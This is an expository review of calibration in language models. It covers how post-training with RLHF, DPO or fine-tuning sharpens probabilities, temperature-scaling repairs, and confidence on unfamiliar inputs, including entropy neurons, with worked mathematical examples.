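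Calibration varies among the newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had each model judge all four options separately, so one in four of the proposed answers was correct. Three models had errors below 5 points, and the other three had errors between 13 and 19 points.

The smaller Gemma model had the lowest error in that column, 2.1 points, but its judgements did little to separate true answers from false ones. A forecaster who gave every option a 25% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated and would have a Brier score of 0.1875, almost the same as the Gemma model's 0.188. The larger Gemma model scored 0.180, barely better. Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at 0.099, combined a low calibration error with judgements that separated true answers from false ones.

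The same base model can be close to calibrated in the probabilities it computes and badly miscalibrated in the ones it writes down. When the prompt asked for a percentage, calibration errors ranged from 17 to 52 points, and a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" gave errors between 27 and 41. Since only a quarter of the options are correct, underconfidence alone can produce an error of at most 25 points, so in nearly all cases the models must have been giving high percentages to wrong answers. This is unsurprising for a model that imitates how people write percentages.

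### Answers in the model's own words

Most of what people ask language models to do is not multiple choice. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of semantic calibration, which concerns the meaning of a free answer. They tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

There were four sets of questions. GSM8K contains school math word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly harder, competition-level problems. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions that its makers chose because earlier OpenAI models had trouble with them.

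In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model must find the total. Each prompt began with five solved examples in the desired answer style. In the concise style, the answer is just "72". In the sentence style, it is a sentence such as "Natalia sold 72 clips in April and May combined", and the examples deliberately varied their phrasing. In the step-by-step style, used only for mathematics, the model writes out its working before the answer.

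The researchers drew 50 replies to each question, for up to 10,000 questions per set. They sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They then reduced each reply to its core answer. Simple text matching was enough for concise and step-by-step mathematical answers. For the others, a second language model extracted the answer, and on the two factual sets it also judged which answers meant the same. For example, if 35 of the 50 replies give 72, the confidence is 70%, and the prediction counts as correct if 72 is the right answer.

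They measured the error with a smoothed version of the ECE, which blends neighbouring confidences instead of cutting them into bins. They fixed the smoothing width at 0.05, so the result behaves roughly like an ordinary ECE with bins five percentage points wide.

Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether they gave concise answers or full sentences. On the competition-level problems, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031. Calibration was about the same for both styles, which fits the idea that the wording of an answer matters little as long as the model can predict its meaning in advance. Many post-trained models were much less well calibrated.

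SimpleQA is a useful test of calibration because its questions are hard by design, so a model that always guessed confidently would be badly overconfident. The base models' answers varied enough from sample to sample to keep their confidence in line with their low accuracy.

These results also mean that a single proxy would have to work for trivia, obscure facts and two levels of mathematics. Counting how often a name appears with a country might give reasonable confidence on trivia, but it would help little with the math problem about Natalia's clips. A model could still use a different proxy for each kind of question, because the four sets are easy to tell apart.

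A small measured error doesn't prove that calibration is perfect. With this amount of smoothing, the theory guarantees only that a model with a measured error of 0.02 is within 0.07 of some perfectly calibrated predictor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes another test, which leaves the model unchanged, fits a correction to its predictions and measures how much the correction reduces log loss on new text. Any reduction is a lower bound on the calibration error, but a small reduction may only mean that the correction was too simple.

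### Why size mattered in 2022 and not in 2025

Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration did not depend on size among base models answering directly. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Because developers rarely publish how they trained their models, the researchers also used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error.

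The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the clear trend of 2022. In the lettered test, a model has to connect an answer to an arbitrary label. A weak model may favour (A) regardless of the question, or fail to match the answer it would have given to its letter. Larger models are probably better at this. When a model answers in its own words, it has no label to match, and a weak model can be calibrated simply by giving scattered answers. For example, a model whose most common answer appears in 10% of samples and is right 10% of the time is calibrated, though not very useful.

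Kadavath and colleagues also compared four models from a single developer, whereas the later study compared many families with different training data. The questions, prompts and error measures differed too. Nobody can say how much each difference contributes without running both tests on the same models and questions.

The two studies agree that models are not necessarily badly calibrated on hard tasks. As early as 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation across BIG-Bench tasks between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration.

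### Reasoning step by step

Base models are no longer well calibrated on the same mathematics problems when they write out their working first. The three Qwen3 models with calibration errors of at most 0.031 on direct answers had errors between 0.20 and 0.23 when they reasoned step by step. They were underconfident, which is surprising because miscalibrated language models are more often overconfident.

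This happens because of how the experiment defines confidence. Suppose a solution takes eight steps and the model has a 5% chance of making a mistake at each one. About 66% of its sampled solutions then contain no mistakes, since $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. The faulty solutions end in many different numbers, so the right answer is still by far the most common. If this happens on every problem in a set, the most common answer is right almost 100% of the time, but the model's confidence in it, measured as the share of samples that reach it, is only 66%. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern for GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always correct but only a weak plurality of samples gave it.

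In this example, 66% accurately estimates the chance that a single sampled solution is right. It is too low only as an estimate of the chance that the most common answer is right, because voting removes most of the random mistakes and the model's probabilities for its own solutions don't include that effect.

Correcting the underconfidence by moving the model's confidence from 66% towards 100% would lower the log loss by up to 0.41 nats per question, according to the tilting formula in the previous section. This is about eighteen times the reduction from correcting 70% to 60% in the earlier example. The model can't easily make this correction because it hasn't identified its most common answer when it writes the first word.

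The models were well calibrated on these same questions earlier, and the prompt still contains solved examples. Miscalibration can therefore appear even when the subject matter is familiar, and here random mistakes in the working are enough to explain it.

### Testing whether a model can predict its own answers

Nakkiran and colleagues also ran the test their theory suggests, in which a small add-on learns to predict the model's own answers. They used GSM8K and five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three answer styles.

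For each of the fifteen combinations, they sampled 50 replies per question and used only the final answers to train an adapter, a set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. If the model's step-by-step solutions arrived at 72 two thirds of the time, the adapted model should answer "72" with a probability of two thirds, without writing out any steps.

On 2,000 questions kept out of training, they measured how far the adapter fell short:

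$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_{\text{adapter}}(b \mid x)] - H(b \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $b$ is a final answer sampled from the original model, and $H(b \mid x)$ is the uncertainty in that answer. The first term is the adapter's log loss. The second term is the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, so a gap of zero means the adapter reproduces the model's answer frequencies exactly.

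Combinations with a small gap also had a small calibration error, as the theory predicts. The combinations with large gaps and large errors were the step-by-step ones and the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences.

The correlation is weaker evidence than its fifteen points make it seem, because five of them are step-by-step combinations, which make up most of the high end. The plot would look much the same if reasoning made answers hard to predict and separately harmed calibration. The smallest model's sentence answers are more informative, because both prediction and calibration were poor even without written reasoning. They are also an exception to the finding that size makes no difference, and suggest that a model can be too small to predict its own answer when the phrasing varies. But this result comes from one model on one set of questions. A better test would compare direct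 answers that vary in predictability, across several families of models.

### Longer texts

Most of the results showing good calibration concern answers of a few words. For longer texts, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's average log loss on human-written text with its average entropy per token as it generates text. This entropy is the model's expected log loss on its own next token. The two averages would be equal if the model's probabilities matched the distribution of human text.

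In base models the entropy is much higher than the log loss, and the gap grows with the number of tokens generated. This is probably because errors accumulate. Each odd word becomes part of the context for the next one, so the model is soon continuing a text that no person would have written. In the step-by-step result, small mistakes during generation also spread the probability too widely.

By this measure, models of different sizes are about equally miscalibrated on ordinary text, although larger ones seem to do better on code. To illustrate how little scale helps, the paper uses a scaling exponent of −0.10, at which reducing the error by a factor of ten would take $10^{10}$ times as much training data.

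## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes reliability diagrams for GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training. The expected calibration error (ECE) increased about tenfold, from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 for the post-trained one. The questions and answer key were the same, so the difference must come from the change in the model.

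These diagrams, like those of Kadavath and colleagues, pool the probabilities of all the options, which makes the errors look smaller. If a model gives its top answer ten points too much probability and the other three options ten points too little in total, the average error is only five points per option. If OpenAI calculated the ECE this way, the error in the model's confidence in its top answer could be about twice the published figure.

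Post-training doesn't seem to have made GPT-4 less accurate. OpenAI found that the base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in the exams it tried. The post-trained model resembles a forecaster who reads the barometer correctly but exaggerates, and whose forecasts are therefore easy to correct.

### One temperature for three tests

Kadavath and colleagues had tried such a correction a year earlier. They tested versions of their base models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write replies that people are likely to rate highly. These models looked very badly calibrated. The researchers then used *temperature scaling*, which replaces each probability $p(y)$ with

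$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns 90% into 71%. The answers keep the same order of probability, so the model's top answer and its accuracy don't change.

A temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the RLHF model's calibration on three different evaluations. The shared value suggests that RLHF had sharpened the model's probabilities by roughly the same factor on all three. Earlier tests for gender bias are consistent with this, since the RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model run at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues call the temperature experiment a quick one and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can repair.

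Nakkiran and colleagues separated the stages of post-training, which neither of the studies above does. They compared three related models: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and a version trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated over meanings than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

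This fits their theory, because supervised fine-tuning still minimises log loss and DPO does not. But the evidence comes from only one family of models, and the two stages used different data as well as different losses. In their larger collection, the miscalibrated post-trained models were usually overconfident, except on GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, where post-trained models were underconfident, as base models are.

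### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a grader scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely. With nothing to restrain it, this process would favour putting all the probability on the best-scoring reply. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $p$ is the starting model's distribution over replies, $\pi$ is the new one and $r(y)$ is the reward for reply $y$, training tries to maximise

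$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible $\pi$ is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\big(Z\,\pi^*(y)/p(y)\big)$, and substitute it into the objective. The terms in $p$ cancel, leaving

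$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise.

The optimum for reinforcement learning is an exponential tilt with $w(y) = r(y)/\beta$, the same operation that Nakkiran and colleagues use to analyse calibration. Tilting a calibrated model's confidence cannot lower its log loss, so any change that reinforcement learning makes to that confidence raises the loss.

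Suppose a calibrated base model assigns 70% to one answer and 30% to the only alternative, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model can't distinguish the cases where its 70% answer is right from those where it is wrong, so the average reward is 0.7 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second. With $\beta = 0.2$, the tilt multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.2} = e^2 \approx 7.4$, raising them from about 2.3:1 to about 17:1. The model's confidence in that answer rises to 94.5%, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

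The tilt increases the reward. A model that samples its answers with the original probabilities is right in $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of cases, and after the tilt it is right in about 68%. But its log loss rises by 0.30 nats per question. Someone who guesses the weather for a prize faces the same choice. On days when the chance of rain is 90%, saying "rain" every time wins 90% of the prizes, while saying it on nine days out of ten wins only 82%. After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities therefore describe how often it should give each answer to earn a high reward, rather than how likely each answer is to be right.

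The tilt also explains why a single temperature can work so well. With two options, a base confidence of $v$ and the same reward, the temperature that exactly undoes the tilt is

$$T = 1 + \frac{2v - 1}{\beta \ln\big(v/(1-v)\big)}.$$

For $\beta = 0.2$:

| Confidence of the base model | Confidence after the tilt | Temperature that undoes it | Confidence after correction with $T = 3.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
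| 60% | 80.3% | 3.5 | 60.8% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 3.4 | 70.9% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 3.2 | 79.7% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 2.8 | 87.4% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 2.1 | 95.1% |

A temperature of 3.2 restores every confidence between 60% and 90% to within three points of its original value. Near 100%, it would leave the model slightly underconfident. This agrees with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that one temperature "largely" fixed the problem, although other kinds of uniform sharpening would also produce their result. If the reward rose in proportion to the logarithm of the base model's probability, for example, the tilt would raise every probability to the same power, and one temperature would undo it exactly.

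DPO has the same optimum if people's preferences follow a standard model in which the odds of preferring one reply to another are $e^{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}$. Suppose people prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" in 80% of comparisons, so the odds are 4 to 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the optimum multiplies the model's original odds by $4^5 = 1024$, which raises a confidence of 70% to 99.96%. Even an inconsistent preference can therefore remove nearly all the visible uncertainty, though training may stop well before this optimum.

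Whether the uncertainty can then be recovered depends on how the experimenter measures confidence. A temperature can correct the probability of a letter, because 99.8% and 99.99% are different numbers, but both usually look like 100% when confidence is estimated from 50 sampled replies. At 99.8%, all 50 replies agree about 90% of the time, and when they do, no relabelling of the sampled confidence can separate the question from one on which the base model was 99% confident. More samples would help, but weakening the penalty makes the problem worse, and at $\beta = 0.05$ even a base confidence of 70% rises to 99.99%.

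### Supervised fine-tuning can also do harm

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about which stage harms calibration. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B separately on two collections of instructions paired with responses. Alpaca contains 52,000 pairs that an OpenAI model generated, starting from 175 tasks written by people. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, of which they used 11,000 English exchanges. They reduced both collections to the same size to make the comparison fair, then trained for three passes over the data.

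One study tested calibration on three tasks: predicting a token at a random position in general text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and choosing answer letters on MMLU after five solved examples. Fine-tuning generally harmed calibration on all three, and the Alpaca dataset harmed it more than OpenAssistant did. Further training the Alpaca-tuned model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, did not make its calibration significantly worse, even after three passes through the data.

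The harm that supervised fine-tuning does to calibration is consistent with the argument from proper losses, which applies only when the model has a low loss on new cases from the distribution on which it is tested. Three passes over a small collection of instructions can lower the training loss while making the model worse at predicting other text, as happened with the older image classifiers.

Two of the findings support this explanation. Calibration got worse as training went on in almost all of the experiments, and the damage was much smaller when Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small adapter instead of the original weights. With LoRA, additional passes often changed the ECE by only about 0.001. On MMLU, the model fine-tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the original after the first pass, and so was the LoRA version trained on Alpaca. The researchers suggest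 that the model had become better at following instructions. Further passes of full fine-tuning on OpenAssistant then reversed the gain.

The paper's explanation, that the two collections differ in their effect because one is more diverse, is less well supported. A plot of the responses does show that Alpaca's form tight clusters while OpenAssistant's are more spread out, but the collections also differ in tone and in who wrote them. The experiment didn't vary diversity on its own.

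The PPO result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because that stage also used LoRA. Since LoRA prevented most of the damage from instruction tuning, it may have done the same here. The reward also came from rankings of replies to Alpaca instructions, so training on it is unlikely to have much effect on how the model completes a Wikipedia passage. A better test would run PPO on all the weights and evaluate the model on questions like those in its PPO training.

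A newer experiment holds the training data fixed and varies the objective. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trains it further with either supervised fine-tuning, DPO or GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning). All three used the same data, which covered seven benchmarks and included tasks in which the model evaluated its own answers. For tasks that require written reasoning, the supervised version learned from the model's own correct solutions.

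Supervised fine-tuning gave an average ECE of 0.034 and separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Reinforcement learning mainly raised accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model's confidence is as uninformative as before.

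This is better evidence for the effect of the objective than the Mistral comparison, where the data changed too. It also makes it less likely that supervised fine-tuning in itself caused the damage in LLaMA. However, the training data covered the same benchmarks as the tests, so the good calibration may not extend to other kinds of question.

### When post-training seems to improve calibration

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, report that post-training helps. They compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The post-trained versions had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC, at every size and with each of three measures of confidence. (They describe this as agreeing with Zhu and colleagues, but that study found that instruction tuning usually harms calibration.)

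The studies differ in more than their models:

| Study | Models | Test | Source of the confidence | Calibration after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Subset of MMLU | Probability of each letter | Much worse |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Anthropic models with RLHF | Three evaluations | Probability of each option | Much worse, largely repaired by one temperature |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B and two descendants | Open questions | Agreement among 50 replies | Much worse after DPO, better with supervised fine-tuning alone |
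| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B and descendants | General text, names, MMLU | Probability of the next token | Usually worse after instruction tuning, little further change after PPO |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3, several sizes | MMLU-Pro | Average over the whole response, stated number, or hedging words | Better |

The first measure that Tao and colleagues use is based on the model's token probabilities, but it is very different from the probability of a letter. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all $n$ tokens in the response:

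$$\text{confidence} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)\Big)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a response has 20 tokens, of which 19 are predictable wording and one is the answer. If the model gives each of the 19 a probability of 99% and the answer 40%, the confidence by this measure is 94.6%. Raising the answer's probability to 90% only raises the confidence to 98.5%. But if the surrounding words are less predictable, at 80% each, an answer with a probability of 40% gets a confidence of 77%. The measure depends much more on the wording than on the answer, so we can't use it to determine whether post-training preserved the probability of the answer.

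For the second measure, the prompt asked the model to write down a number. For the third, a separate language model judged how uncertain the response sounded, based on words such as "probably". Both measures depend on the model following instructions, which post-training teaches. The prompt also asked for brief reasoning before the answer, and the researchers excluded responses that didn't follow the required format. This probably removed more responses from the base models than from the post-trained models, though it isn't obvious which way that would bias the comparison.

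Higher accuracy can also contribute to the improvement. A model that is always 95% confident has an ECE of 45 points when half its answers are right and 35 points when 60% are. Nakkiran and colleagues found that among overconfident models, accuracy had little relation to calibration error beyond limiting how large the error could be. But accuracy alone doesn't explain the higher AUROC, so the post-trained Qwen3 models' confidence does seem to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better.

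Training that distorts the probabilities a model assigns to answers can leave its stated confidence intact. If a base model usually writes "70%" but sometimes "60%" or "80%", sharpening makes it write "70%" more often without changing the number itself. Training can also teach the model when to use each number. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the percentages GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote were better calibrated than their underlying probabilities, even after temperature scaling. Base models show the reverse, with low calibration error for the probabilities of answer letters and very high error for written percentages. A comparison of base and post-trained models can therefore favor either, depending on the measure.

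The ECE can also hide a change in calibration because it doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images and found no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning. On the benchmark SEED-Bench, the ECE of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model rose only from 10.1 to 13.9 points. But the model's average confidence rose 22 points more than its accuracy. The earlier version was underconfident, with an average confidence of 35% and an accuracy of 43%, and the later version was overconfident, with an average confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 64%.

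On another benchmark, the same model's ECE fell from 20.7 to 9.6 points, although the model again went from underconfident to overconfident. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in five of the six comparisons across the two benchmarks and three pairs of models. The exception was Qwen-VL, which became more underconfident on the second benchmark. These results are compatible with a general increase in confidence, which improves calibration if the model started out underconfident and harms it otherwise.

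### Borrowing the base model's confidence

If the base model is calibrated and post-training mainly sharpens its probabilities, developers can use the base model to recalibrate the post-trained model. They run both models on the same questions and choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's confidence closest to the base model's. In the worked example, the post-trained model's 94.5% and the base model's 70% give a temperature of about 3.4. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, this method doesn't require questions with known answers.

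This works only where the two models would give the same answer. Post-training also changes answers, sometimes for the better. GPT-4 became much more accurate on TruthfulQA after RLHF, so the base model's confidence would be a poor guide there. Suppose the models agree on 800 of 1,000 questions, with an average base confidence of 70% and 70% of the answers correct. On the other 200, the base model gives the descendant's answers an average probability of 25%, but half of them are correct. Matching the base model's confidence on all 1,000 questions would give the descendant an average confidence of 61%, while its accuracy is 66%.

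Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA, 2025) addresses this by fitting the temperature only on questions where the models agree. In the invented example, this removes the bias from the fit. The temperature may still be wrong for the remaining 200 questions, because post-training did more than sharpen the probabilities on those. BaseCal (2026) also uses the base model to recalibrate the post-trained model.

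### No proxy required

In the worked example, the base model's 70% was exactly right, but training on the reward produced a model that was 94.5% confident and right 70% of the time. A changed objective can therefore cause overconfidence after post-training even if the base model didn't use a proxy. Experiments that hold the questions or the training data fixed suggest that the changed objective is a large part of the explanation. Where supervised fine-tuning worsened calibration, a likely cause is repeated training on a small dataset, which also doesn't involve a proxy in the base model.

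The overconfidence is also not evidence against a proxy. Suppose the base model had arrived at its 70% by counting how often two names occur together, and that this method was well calibrated on familiar questions. The tilt depends only on the base model's probabilities and the rewards, so it would produce the same 94.5%, and the same temperature would undo it. A successful repair shows that the base model's probabilities were still recoverable after post-training, but not how the base model arrived at them. On familiar questions, a faithful predictor and a well-calibrated proxy would give the same results before post-training, after it and after the repair. Telling them apart requires testing the base model, or a descendant whose sharpening has been undone, on questions where the proxy differs from the right probability.

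## What happens to the probabilities on unfamiliar inputs

A network produces probabilities for any input it can process, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Training on log loss hardly constrains the probabilities on these unfamiliar inputs, so they depend on how the learned function happens to extend beyond the data. Most research on this uses image classifiers, and the findings seem at first to conflict. Networks often become less confident as their inputs get stranger, but some provably become almost certain.

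### Drift towards the best constant guess

A classifier that had to give the same probabilities for every input would get the lowest log loss by giving each class's share of its training data. A forecaster does the same by giving a 30% chance of rain every morning where it rains on 30% of days. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) calls this the optimal constant solution, and finds that networks' outputs tend to move towards it as inputs become less familiar.

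In one of the simpler experiments, the researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in their normal position, then showed it images of the digit 6 rotated further and further. Its average output moved closer to the constant guess, which gives each digit roughly the same probability. The researchers also trained networks to predict a value together with a margin of error. On unfamiliar inputs the margin grew, as expected if the outputs were approaching the constant guess. The margin would have shrunk if the outputs had been shrinking towards zero.

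The main study used eight training sets and tested the networks on changed inputs, such as sketches instead of photographs, or skin images of patients from another country. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a separate, simple classifier to tell test examples from training examples. This classifier scores 0.5 if it can't tell the two sets apart and 1 if it always can. The higher the score, the closer the networks' outputs usually were to the constant guess.

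A network can drift towards the constant guess and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a classifier with ten equally common classes is 98% confident and 97% accurate on clear images, but 70% confident and 45% accurate on noisy ones. Its confidence has moved towards the constant guess of 10%, but its accuracy has fallen further, so it is overconfident by 25 points on the noisy images. Kang and colleagues measured the distance to the constant guess, and we can't tell from that distance whether confidence fell by the right amount.

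The researchers think the drift occurs because a trained network's weights respond mainly to the few directions that the features of training inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input produces features that lie partly outside these directions, so the signal gets weaker from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the network's biases, which are constants it adds regardless of the input. When the researchers replaced the signal at a late layer with zeros, the output was close to the constant guess. They also proved part of this explanation for a simplified kind of network, in which an unfamiliar input produces a large output only if its features lie close to a single direction in every layer.

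There are exceptions. Images altered to fool a network produced stronger signals than normal ones, and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. The same happened when a network trained to estimate age from photographs received faces with speckled noise. It predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a proxy for wrinkles. If so, the signal didn't weaken because the network treated the noise as strong evidence of age.

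All of these networks were classifiers or regressors trained for a single task. The only one that took text as input was DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify Amazon reviews. The DistilBERT experiment is the weakest, because the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would bring the outputs closer to the constant guess.

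The constant guess that a network's predictions approach on unfamiliar inputs depends on what it learned to predict. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible response to an image. The reward was 1 for naming the right one of ten classes, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining, so the best constant guess is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the images got noisier, the network's predictions approached these values, and a program that chose the response with the highest predicted reward abstained more often. For a base model, the best constant guess is the frequency of each token in the corpus. A base model whose predictions fully matched these frequencies would assign "the" the same probability of a few percent after every context, and would be no more likely than usual to write "I don't know".

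### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed the opposite for classifiers built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. These classifiers are almost always highly confident on inputs far enough from the training data.

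The reason is geometric. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each one. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. After a while it stays in a single region, where the network's score for class $k$ (its *logit*, which the network then converts into a probability) is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k.$$

Here $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for that region. Unless the slopes of the top two classes are exactly equal, the gap between their scores grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases. The probability of the top class then approaches 100%, even though the input has not become more typical of that class. With two classes and a gap of $0.5\alpha - 1$, for example, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 4$, 98% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.99% at $\alpha = 20$.

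This is consistent with the drift that Kang and colleagues observed, because their inputs were never that extreme. A pixel has a maximum brightness, so nobody can multiply an image by 1,000. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that limits like this keep confidence from becoming arbitrarily high, but it can still be high.

Hein and colleagues also developed a training method that lowers confidence on inputs far from the training data. Networks trained this way had about the same test error as ordinary ones and were still highly confident on familiar images. Two networks can therefore have similar error and confidence on familiar inputs but differ greatly in their confidence on unfamiliar ones.

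Neither result carries over directly to language models. Most language models normalise the final hidden state (a list of $d$ numbers) just before computing token scores, usually with LayerNorm or a close relative. LayerNorm subtracts the average of these numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which gives the result a length of $\sqrt{d}$, or about 27.7 in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with $d = 768$. Multiplying the hidden state by 1,000 before this step would not change the output, so confidence can't grow without limit as Hein and colleagues describe. A hidden state that had become weak would also be scaled back to full length. Kang and colleagues still found the same drift in small image networks with layer normalisation. But in a language model, confidence depends on the direction of the final hidden state, and researchers have found neurons that adjust this confidence.

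### Neurons that adjust confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied two kinds of neuron in language models with up to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA2 7B. One kind, *entropy neurons*, had puzzled earlier researchers because they have large output weights but hardly affect any token's score directly.

To convert the hidden state into scores, the model multiplies it by a matrix. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the hidden state have almost no effect on the result, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to these. They make the hidden state longer without changing the part that matters for the scores. LayerNorm then scales everything back to the standard length, which shrinks that part. If $h$ is the hidden state and the neuron adds $n$ at right angles to it, the effect is approximately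 the same as raising the temperature to

$$T = \sqrt{1 + \frac{|n|^2}{|h|^2}}.$$

A neuron that doubles the length of the hidden state has the same effect as a temperature of 2, which lowers 90% confidence in one of two options to 75%.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activity at its average value and measured how much the model's loss on web text changed. They then repeated the measurement while preventing LayerNorm from adjusting to the change. Holding LayerNorm fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

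One of these six neurons acts as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect is especially strong on repeated text. The researchers repeated 100-token passages so that the model could predict the second half by copying the first. When they stopped the neuron from becoming more active than it had been in the first half, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming much more certain.

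*Token frequency neurons* change the scores directly, by an amount proportional to the logarithm of each token's frequency. Stolfo and colleagues looked for them in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, whose training corpus is public. The more uncertain this model is, the closer its output is to the token frequencies of the corpus, and some neurons move the output in that direction. The one they examined most closely does so by making common tokens less likely, which works because the model on average predicts those tokens more often than they occur.

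A base model thus contains neurons that can move its output towards the best constant guess. If the context contained no useful information, a faithful predictor would also fall back on token frequencies, so these neurons alone aren't evidence of a proxy. The main experiments used ordinary web text and repeated passages from it, so we can't tell from them whether the neurons become more active on unfamiliar material or adjust confidence by the right amount there.

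Later experiments support the idea that some neurons mainly control confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling the three strongest of these "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Medium reduced entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Entropy neurons may also affect which information a model uses. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that when the prompt contradicted what a model had learned in training, disabling entropy neurons was more likely than disabling random neurons to change which of the two the model relied on.

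*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests whether entropy neurons explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models. It finds largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights, and concludes that these neurons don't explain the difference. But the comparison covers only the weights, and the same neurons could still be more or less active after post-training.

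### A changed answer format

None of these mechanisms predicts whether a language model will be overconfident or underconfident on a particular set of unfamiliar questions. The most direct evidence comes from tests in which researchers changed one thing about a familiar task.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their base models were well calibrated when choosing among lettered options. Replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above" spoiled this calibration. On MMLU, where nearly all questions still have a sensible answer after the change, accuracy fell sharply and calibration for option (D) became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely.

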